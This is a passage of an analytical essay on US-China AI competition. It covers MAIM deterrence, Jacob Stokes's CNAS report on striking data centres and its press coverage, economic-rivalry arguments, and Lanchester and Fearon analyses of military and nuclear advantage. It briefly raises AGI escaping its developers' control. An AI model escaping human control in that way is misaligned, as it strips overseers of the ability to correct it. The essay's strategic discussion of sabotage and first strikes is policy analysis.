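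MAD and MAIM differ in what triggers a response. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack. Its opponent decides whether to attack, and would find it hard to launch hundreds of warheads by mistake or unnoticed. Under MAIM, a state must disrupt a project before it produces the capability that everyone fears. With no launch to detect, the state must respond to a training run that may not lead to superintelligence and may take place in a building that looks exactly like its neighbours.

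MAIM also differs from MAD in its timing. A submarine commander can wait until there is no doubt that an attack has taken place, because the missiles on board will still work afterwards. That ability to wait is much of what makes MAD stable. Under MAIM, a state that waits for certainty may lose its chance to act, because once a rival has a superintelligence that can defend its data centres, it may be too late to sabotage them. MAIM therefore does not remove the pressure that Fearon described. If deterrence fails and a rival makes a serious bid for superintelligence, other states still have to choose between fighting now and accepting worse terms later.

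The two threats also deter in different ways. Nuclear retaliation makes the expected loss enormous, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Sabotage mostly lowers the chance of success, which they call deterrence by denial. This difference matters because a government can bear the loss of a data centre. If it values dominance at 100 times the cost of its AI project, the risk of losing the project will deter it only if it thinks its chance of success is below 1%. If the attempt fails, it can rebuild and try again. MAIM would therefore need sabotage that almost always works, and keeps working, or else the fear of further escalation.

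Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Unnoticed sabotage may delay a project, but the victim may blame its own engineers and learns nothing about the risk of trying again. To deter another attempt, the saboteur has to reveal that someone is willing to interfere, which gives the victim a reason to retaliate. American and Soviet leaders did not have this problem, because each side wanted the other to know about its missiles.

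MAIM also operates among states that already have nuclear weapons, which is the best reason to think that sabotage would stay limited and to doubt that anyone would escalate to more severe attacks, such as bombing a data centre. A country whose data centre has been hacked has to consider its rival's warheads before it responds with bombs, and the rival has to do the same before bombing the data centre in the first place. If superintelligence threatened to make those warheads useless, both countries would have to decide whether to attack while they still trusted their warheads to work.

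### What Stokes proposed

The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wrote in Time magazine that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted to enforce a worldwide ban on training very powerful AI, and the ban would also bind the countries enforcing it. Three years later, Jacob Stokes considered a different reason for such an attack, which was to stop China from building something that the United States was also trying to build.

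Stokes helps to run the Indo-Pacific programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president. His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), came out on 27 August. He does not predict that AGI will arrive. He assumes a world in which it exists or is about to, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do in four phases:

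- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One of them is on the cusp of it.
- One has AGI and the other doesn't.
- Both have it.

Fearon's logic applies most strongly in the second phase, when one country can see a large loss coming and might still prevent it. By the third phase, an attack may be too late, because bombs could destroy the computers that run the system but not every copy of its weights. A strike would therefore achieve the most when the evidence for it was weakest. Stokes adds that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then believe it was in the second phase while its rival thought both were still in the first.

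Stokes is also less sure than Aschenbrenner or *Superintelligence Strategy* that the winner would become dominant. AGI could increase a country's power by speeding up its economy, strengthening its influence over information or giving it new weapons. It could also escape its developers' control or upset politics at home. But a country would have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of doing the same things, and sometimes this "could prove unworkable". If the conversion takes years, a rival has time to catch up or bargain, and much less reason to start a war.

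If China did get ahead, perhaps through what Stokes calls a "surprise technological breakthrough", he thinks the United States would have several options short of force. It could try diplomacy, or it could reverse-engineer or steal the Chinese system. Stokes thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology justifies this, but he notes that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for that kind of spying for decades. The United States could also sabotage the system through infiltration or cyberattack. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian article on the report, he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", partly because states have to some extent come to accept them as normal conduct below the threshold of war.

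Stokes places bombing last among the options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling kinetic attacks the option that would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He says conventional weapons could destroy a data centre, but that bombing one would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. His ladder of escalation is much the same as the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, with diplomacy and theft added near the bottom. But Stokes is advising one government on how to avoid losing, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe what any frightened state might do and want to use that fear to hold everyone back.

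The report ends with nine recommendations, one of which is to hold a "scenario exercise" on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. In such an exercise, officials play through an imagined crisis to learn what information they would need and what choices they would face. Stokes said at an online event in early September that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. The report also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, lists an article in which Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping and agree on ways to prevent accidents.

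### How the press reported it

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Stokes had urged the United States to consider military strikes, including preventive ones. Other outlets repeated the story in blunter terms. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes his idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". TechRadar's headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers", and Dir.bg's headline overstated Stokes's role by calling him an adviser to Obama himself. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the strikes as a recommendation.

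Some small changes alter the meaning. In Wilkins's article, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems. TechRadar uses the same quotation but says that the United States *should* do so. A "laggard state" is whichever country is behind, currently China. Both articles also claim that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge.

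Stokes proposed an exercise to examine whether and how to intervene, not the bombing of China. He listed bombing as the last and most dangerous way of intervening, and warned about escalation. But the headlines had some basis, because he does want American officials to plan for the possibility, which would include choosing targets and weapons and weighing the risk of a general war. Some critics objected to such planning too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness".

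The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper known for its nationalist tone, replied with an editorial calling the report "highly inflammatory". It said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism", and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also argued that extreme ideas might one day become policy, because CNAS has long advised the US government and its people often move into official jobs. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. The editorial did acknowledge that Stokes had warned of escalation.

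The Global Times was less fair about what Stokes had said at the online event. He had compared AI to nuclear weapons, whose science an earlier generation of officials had to learn before they could "work backwards from the science to the policy implications". The newspaper took this as a "frank admission" that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. It also wrote of a "preemptive strike", which implies that China was about to attack. The strikes under discussion were preventive, which are harder to justify, so the more precise word would have helped the newspaper's case.

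The Global Times editorial is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a real attack, but better evidence that the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* to make escalation ladders clear would be hard to follow. Stokes was speaking for a think tank, ranked his options by danger and put bombing last, yet the newspaper still presented his list as a preview of American policy. If the Pentagon published a similar list to help keep the peace, Chinese officials would have far more reason to read it as a threat.

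## The case that AI competition is economic rivalry

Despite their disagreements, Aschenbrenner and Stokes both write about AI mainly as a source of power over other states. Other writers think the United States and China are mostly competing for sales, productivity and growth, much as the United States and Japan did in the 1980s. They offer four arguments: military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race; the competition has no finish line; countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it; and companies that profit from talk of a race have exaggerated it.

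### Scharre's test for an arms race

The argument from definition comes from Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scharre, a colleague of Stokes at CNAS, borrows his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace on arms races and escalation. Wallace set several conditions:

- At least two countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- They do so because of military competition between them, not for domestic reasons.
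- Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- They have roughly comparable capabilities.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but he thinks they fail the first. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. A budget growing at 5% a year doubles in 14 years, while one growing at 25% doubles in about three.

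Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Doubling this would have raised total spending by less than 1%. The Pentagon would have had to add about $35 billion, seven times its existing AI spending, for AI alone to lift the whole budget's growth from 5% to 10%. Scharre later told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI had reached roughly 1% of the budget, and he called the contest an "adoption competition". Private companies invest far more in AI, but mostly not in weapons.

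But a test based on total budgets can miss a race in one kind of weapon. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, well above Wallace's threshold, though small budgets often grow quickly. The 2021 request was less than a sixth of the estimate for the year before, so these figures depend heavily on what people count as AI.

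AI also has both civilian and military uses. Private investors paid to develop Claude before the Pentagon used it in the Maven system. A country might therefore build up military capability with money that doesn't appear in its defence budget. This weakens Scharre's test more than any dispute over how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

A commercial lead does not automatically become a military one, though. New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* (2019) observes that organisations must change how they work before they can benefit from dual-use AI. The article makes this point about civilian uses, but the same is true of armies.

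### Dangers without an arms race

Wallace's test measures how quickly budgets grow, not how dangerous the weapons are. Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but still thinks military competition in AI could leave every country worse off.

He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, gave an example in 2016 when he asked what the United States should do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the machines decided badly. Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow a battle well enough to stop it. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt a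 war between two states.

Scharre also worries that armed forces will skip tests. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so competition with China would add to existing pressure. AI systems are harder to test than aircraft because they can fail in ways their developers did not foresee.

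Scharre wanted the Pentagon to invest more in testing and to avoid talk of an arms race, because such talk might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. Hegseth did nearly the opposite when he ordered new models into service within 30 days of release. A country can skip tests or automate hastily without a large increase in its defence budget.

### A competition with no finish line

The space race ended, at least in the public mind, when Americans landed on the Moon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that no comparable event would end the competition in AI. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, expect any military advantage from AI to be temporary, because rivals would copy it. To make a lead permanent, they argue, the winner would have to conquer its rival, threaten it with annihilation, or destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch indefinitely.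 They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

They expect leads to be short mainly because knowledge spreads to competitors. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also copy by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

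Sometimes a developer that is behind only needs to know that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. A leader that speeds up can therefore help its rivals speed up too. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers would fall much further behind without American work to follow.

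Arbel and Tokson also doubt that an early lead would bring lasting control of the market. AI products have few network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. People find it hard to leave a social network because their friends are there, but they can switch chatbots in minutes.

They concede that some leads last for decades, citing stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits on chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that experienced workers cannot fully write down. AI depends on ideas that spread quickly, but also on chips that only a few companies can make, so the leader in chips may keep its advantage even if everyone learns the same methods.

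Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, gives more weight to chips in his Foreign Affairs essay. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, and Kahl does not expect that lead to disappear. He objects to the idea of a single race because a country can lead in one part of AI and trail in another. The United States might stay ahead in the most capable models while China sells cheaper ones around the world and puts AI into more factories and robots.

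Kahl does not deny that the two countries compete militarily. He and Mitre count at least five races with China in an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations. An American official could accept Kahl's whole argument about fragmentation and still want to win all five races.

AI that improves itself is the hardest case for the argument that the AI race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson accept that it could produce a lasting lead if progress became exponential, but they expect diminishing returns. So far, each equal improvement in a model has tended to require several times as much computing power as the one before. If each step took ten times as much, a country with seven times its rival's computing power would be less than one step ahead, provided both had equally good methods and used their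 chips in the same way.

But one step might matter a lot in a war, and self-improving AI might find better methods instead of needing more chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader, and that its rivals would soon have self-improving systems too. Even then, the rivals might not catch up. If both sides' capability doubled every three months, a follower six months behind would always have a quarter of the leader's capability.

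Both sides can also cite history. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It also claims that the gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, much less than the eight months CAISI estimated in spring 2026. By either estimate, leaks have kept the American lead short but have not ended it.

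### Ding's theory of diffusion

In the 1980s many people in Washington feared that Japan would overtake the United States by dominating new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks they were wrong to assume that the country with the most advanced industries would have the strongest economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology.

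A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and combines well with other inventions. Such technologies take decades to raise productivity because companies must reorganise and workers must learn new skills. A country therefore needs many ordinary engineers who can apply the technology, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

Ding bases the theory on three industrial revolutions, which *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and debates. In Britain, evening lectures at mechanics' institutes helped train a large class of engineers, and machinery spread through many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had the more celebrated scientists, but the United States became more productive by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts.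 A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers across more of the economy and had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

A country can invent a technology first and still gain less from it than another country. In a simple example, countries A and B have economies of equal size, and the technology raises output by 20% wherever people use it. A invents it and extends it to another 2% of its economy each year. B gets it five years later but extends it to another 4% each year.

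| Years after A's invention | Share of A's economy using it | Gain in A's output | Share of B's economy using it | Gain in B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| 20 | 40% | 8% | 60% | 12% |

B catches up with A after ten years and is well ahead after 20. Its total gain since the invention overtakes A's after about 17 years. If B were only seven months late, it would catch up after 14 months. When delays are as short as those between American and Chinese models, the speed of adoption soon matters more than the date of invention.

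The example assumes that each country's gain depends only on its own adoption. If A could use its five-year lead to disarm B, the later years of the table would no longer apply. Ding's theory is about growth, so it cannot rule this out. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book is meant to explain how technology made Britain the leader in productivity, not everything that made it a great power.

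Daniel Drezner, a reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that the theory helps policymakers, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose, and few politicians plan decades ahead. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States partly because it had too few people but mainly because it was unwilling to reform its economy. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would need only about a quarter of American output per person to have an economy as large.

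Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a large population costs a lot to support and govern. He adds that Japan was a serious challenger, with an economy that reached 71% of the size of America's, compared with about 65% for China's now. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to train the people who would spread AI through the economy.

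Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies, because it could replace workers and drive its own spread. This objection matters most for the risk of war. New technologies take decades to spread because people have to redesign factories and learn new skills. If AI could do much of that work itself, the country that invented it might also be the first to use it everywhere, and its rivals might have years rather than decades to respond.

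Even slow diffusion can have military consequences, because economic strength pays for military strength. Scharre gives the example of industrialisation. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

But this change took more than a century, and some latecomers, such as Germany and Japan, industrialised in time to become great powers. A shift this slow gives rivals time to adapt, so Fearon's commitment problem is much weaker.

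### When firms compete and nations gain

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is another's loss, as with market share, which adds up to 100%, while in a positive-sum game all the players can gain. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that the leading AI companies are in something close to a zero-sum contest and that people wrongly assume the same is true of the companies' home countries. If OpenAI loses a customer to Moonshot, it loses revenue, but if Chinese hospitals use AI to treat patients more cheaply, American hospitals lose nothing and can do the same.

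The fiercest competition may be within the United States rather than between the two countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, as saying that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

Writing for CEPA, James Lewis agrees that profit drives innovation in AI, but he would judge nations as well as companies partly by market share. David Sacks also treats market share as a measure of success when he defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. A country can gain market share only if another loses it, even if both grow richer. So people who describe the contest as economic don't always mean that everyone can win.

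Governments also care about their strength relative to others. In the example above, both countries grow richer, but after 20 years B's output is 112 to A's 108, about 4% more. If A's government were worried about a future war, it might count this gap as a loss. The gap would still be a poor reason to start a war, because it would usually matter less than allies, geography or nuclear weapons. Growth that benefits both countries makes peace easier to keep, unless AI changes their relative strength quickly and by much more than 4%.

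Countries can also use economic ties to coerce rivals and do them serious harm without military force. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so countries that build data centres depend on foreign suppliers. The Bennett School expects this dependence to last, and it accuses the United States of using its control of key infrastructure to punish countries that oppose its interests. It sensibly advises smaller powers to find out where they are vulnerable instead of choosing a side in an arms race.

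### Who profits from the race story

Research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which Transformer's article draws on, supports the argument that the public should distrust the story of a race with China because technology companies have spread it and used it to seek government money and lighter regulation.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI also urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. The warnings may not have won them the contracts, since the Pentagon had other reasons to buy software.

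Companies have used the same story against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

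The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found that similar arguments had been used against competition and privacy rules. The race story appeals to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes Republicans warning against overregulation and Democrats promising that well-designed rules would not slow the country down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. One example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave very high estimates of how many the Soviet Union would soon have. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer.

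However, someone who stands to gain from a warning about China may still be right. Suppose that a company selling AI to the Pentagon would warn about China with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it were not. Someone who had put the probability of danger at 50% should raise it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, after hearing the warning. The warning is therefore very weak evidence of danger, but the company's motive for giving it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Whether China is trying to reach AGI first depends on what its government and companies are doing.

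The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports and says they would help America win. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Profit can explain why both companies talk about winning, but it doesn't show which of them is right about exports.

Transformer also has an interest, which it declares. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links to Anthropic and funded think tanks that influenced Biden's chip policy. The article criticises that influence anyway, which makes it more credible. Similarly, Amodei's call for American companies to slow down is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than his call for chip controls, because it could cost Anthropic money.

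## Whether an AI lead would bring decisive military power

Losing the AI race would be dangerous if a lead brought a decisive military advantage, though companies that profit from the race may exaggerate the danger. To have that advantage over a nuclear power, the leader would have to be able to win a non-nuclear war and also stop the loser from launching its warheads. AI might transform non-nuclear warfare without making it possible to stop a launch.

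### 300 jets against 950 drones

A study published in January 2026 by the RAND Corporation, an institute that advises the American armed forces, examines how AI could change four competitions in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyberattack against cyber defence (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). According to a notice of the study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), it advises the American armed forces to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience", where mass means large numbers of cheap weapons.

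ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the study. One air force has 300 advanced autonomous jets, able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost. It loses to an air force with 950 cheaper, simpler drones.

The result comes from equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, devised around the time of the First World War. Let *A* be the number of jets still flying and *B* the number of drones. Each jet destroys drones at a rate *a*, and each drone destroys jets at a rate *b*. The two forces then shrink at these speeds:

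d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Under this law, a force twice as large is four times as strong. In older forms of fighting, it was only twice as strong, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*.

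If a jet is nine times as effective as a drone, 300 jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950 drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500. When the last jet falls, about 304 drones remain, the square root of the difference. The other 646 have been lost, or about two for each jet. The jets would destroy nine drones for each jet lost only if the two sides had equal numbers.

ScienceBlog writes that the drones win "every time", but that is because the equations leave out chance. They also assume that all the aircraft arrive together, that each can find and shoot at any enemy, and that none retreats or runs out of fuel or missiles. The drones' margin is narrow, since 900 of them would only have drawn with the jets, and fairly small changes reverse the result.

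| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drones | about 304 |
| Each jet is 11 times as effective as a drone | Jets | about 89 |
| Only 850 drones reach the battle | Jets | about 99 |
| The drones attack in two equal waves | Jets | about 200 |
| The battle breaks up into one-to-one duels | Jets | about 194 |

In the last row, numbers count only once, so the jets lose about 106 aircraft (950 ÷ 9) and win easily. The jets might also win by shooting first. The Army War College also names Hughes's salvo equations, which model a battle as an exchange of missile volleys instead of steady fire. A side that fires early can destroy much of the enemy force before the enemy fires back. An air force might therefore gain more from AI that finds the drones sooner than from AI that flies its jets better.

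The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The Americans could still overwhelm it with three times as many aircraft. Heitzenrater and colleagues think this is probably about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent, according to ScienceBlog. A higher limit would change the result considerably. An earlier RAND calculation, discussed in History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own*, gave American fighters a 27-to-1 advantage over Chinese ones. At that ratio, 300 jets could beat up to about 1,560 drones. Tank losses in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example, were even more lopsided, but Iraq had almost no air cover, so that war is weak evidence about a fight between the United States and China.

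Price usually determines which side can field the larger force. China's piloted J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The robotic fighter needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile, because it has no pilot to keep in training. At that price ratio, the 950 drones in the example would cost about a third less than the 300 jets. On equal budgets, the drones would win unless each jet was more than 22 times (4.7²) as effective as a drone.

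On this account, AI matters mainly because it lets a country fly large numbers of pilotless aircraft, each of which only has to be good enough. A rival whose models are seven or eight months behind may already have software that is good enough, and could make up the difference by building more aircraft. But small advantages matter more between equal forces. If two air forces have the same number of aircraft and one has software that makes each aircraft 20% more effective, the square law predicts that it will win with about 41% of its aircraft left. The other side could cancel the advantage by building 10% more aircraft, if it had the money and the time.

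### Why better sensors may not clear the fog

Lanchester's equations assume both sides can see what they are shooting at. AI should help them see, because it can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts. Heitzenrater and colleagues doubt that AI will make battlefields transparent, because the hiding side can use it too. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time the movement of real forces for gaps in satellite coverage.

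An earlier article in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, explains why software that detects fakes might not help. A detector has to learn the small statistical differences between real and fake signals, so it needs examples of both. An army could add the marks of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, and a detector trained on that traffic would learn to associate those marks with real signals.

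The RAND study also makes a mathematical argument. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is what computer scientists call NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. ScienceBlog concludes that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time, but an approximate answer can still be good enough. Planning the shortest route for a delivery lorry with many stops is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find very good routes every day. An approximate answer is enough for an attacker that needs to find most of an enemy's tanks, but not for one that must find every nuclear missile.

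AI may change command less than people expect. Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units choose how to reach them, rather than adopt a single AI general who directs everything or swarms of machines that decide for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and faster thinking at both levels would not remove that gap.

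In cyber conflict, attackers have the easier job today, because they need to find only one weakness in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer weaknesses. But an intruder who took over the AI that guards a network might gain control of everything it protects.

James Fearon, whose theory of the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack, takes a similar view of conventional war. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appeared in September 2025 in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better targeting makes them easier to hit. He also thinks new weapons will take time to matter. Even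 if an AI designed a superb drone swarm, people would have to build the factories, settle many disputes about how to run them, and train an army to use the drones.

Fearon allows an exception. If only one side had AI that could find and close the gaps in its own networks while shutting down the enemy's sensors and communications, that side could gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such AI, war might become slightly less likely, because no general could be sure that hackers hadn't already broken into the systems a complicated attack would rely on.

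Fearon and the RAND study are not independent sources. Edward Geist, one of the study's seven authors, also wrote the book that Fearon relies on for much of his argument about sensors.

### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can do

Fearon's main argument is that even superintelligent AI is very unlikely to free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Before 1945, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do the greatest harm to the enemy's people, but a nuclear missile can destroy a city while the defending army is still intact. Strategists call this change the nuclear revolution, and it results in mutual assured destruction when both sides have well-protected arsenals.

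North Korea is the clearest example of nuclear weapons protecting a weak country. It has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, so without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally it would be almost helpless against a determined great power. Its warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more. Fearon infers that a country could become enormously rich through AI and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power.

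Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more. So AI could help a country take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. For example, he thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons, might lose its independence after such a defeat, but the United States would not.

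To escape retaliation altogether, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, which destroys all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can launch them, or a nearly perfect defence against whatever it does launch.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, bombers, missile lorries and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 100 such targets and each attack has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a 99.9% chance per attack, that rises to about 90%, and with a 90% chance per attack, it falls to about 1 in 38,000. Real failures would not be independent, because a single wrong assumption about how submarines hide could make many attacks fail at once.

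The attacker also couldn't find out in advance which of these figures was right. A disarming strike happens once, against an opponent who is trying to defeat it, and nobody can rehearse all of it, whereas an air traffic control system runs every day, so engineers can see it fail and correct it. An AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about the enemy's equipment and behaviour, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell a good forecast of success from a misleading one.

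A perfect defence would face the same difficulty. It would have to work the first time, against weapons its designers might never have seen, and the enemy would choose when and how to attack. It would also have to stop more than missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and thinks a state might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way.

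Defenders have many possible countermeasures, and most of them do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

| What AI might help an attacker do | What the defender could do |
|---|---|
| Track submarines at sea | Move them to waters that no enemy ship can enter, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior |
| Find mobile missile launchers and bombers | Build decoys, hide bombers or keep some of them in the air |
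| Break into command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes |
| Shoot down missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by sea |

Russia is already doing some of this. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead long distances under water, apparently partly because it fears that American missile defences will improve. Random choices are especially useful. If a commander decides where to send a missile lorry by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will let an enemy predict the result.

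Fearon admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about some imaginable powers, such as an AI's ability to quickly brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks that country would probably have worse problems than nuclear weapons. He compares arguments that assume such powers to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If superintelligence can do anything that physics permits, no policy can protect against it. Racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

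### Could a first strike be good enough?

A rival could threaten most of Britain's ability to retaliate without making all the world's oceans transparent, because Britain normally has only one missile submarine on patrol and the rival would need to follow only that one. AI might pick out a submarine's faint traces by comparing data from thousands of cheap underwater sensors and drones. On land, missile lorries need roads and bases, and software that checks every new satellite image could identify where they usually go. Fearon is right that a cyberattack would probably have only a temporary effect, but an attacker that had found these weapons might only need to disrupt the enemy's communications for half an hour, until its missiles arrived.

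Attackers can also test part of such a plan. During the Cold War, American submarines secretly followed Soviet missile submarines for weeks at a time. A navy that did this to every enemy boat for a year would know it could find them, but not whether it could sink them all within minutes, or whether the enemy had noticed and was preparing a surprise.

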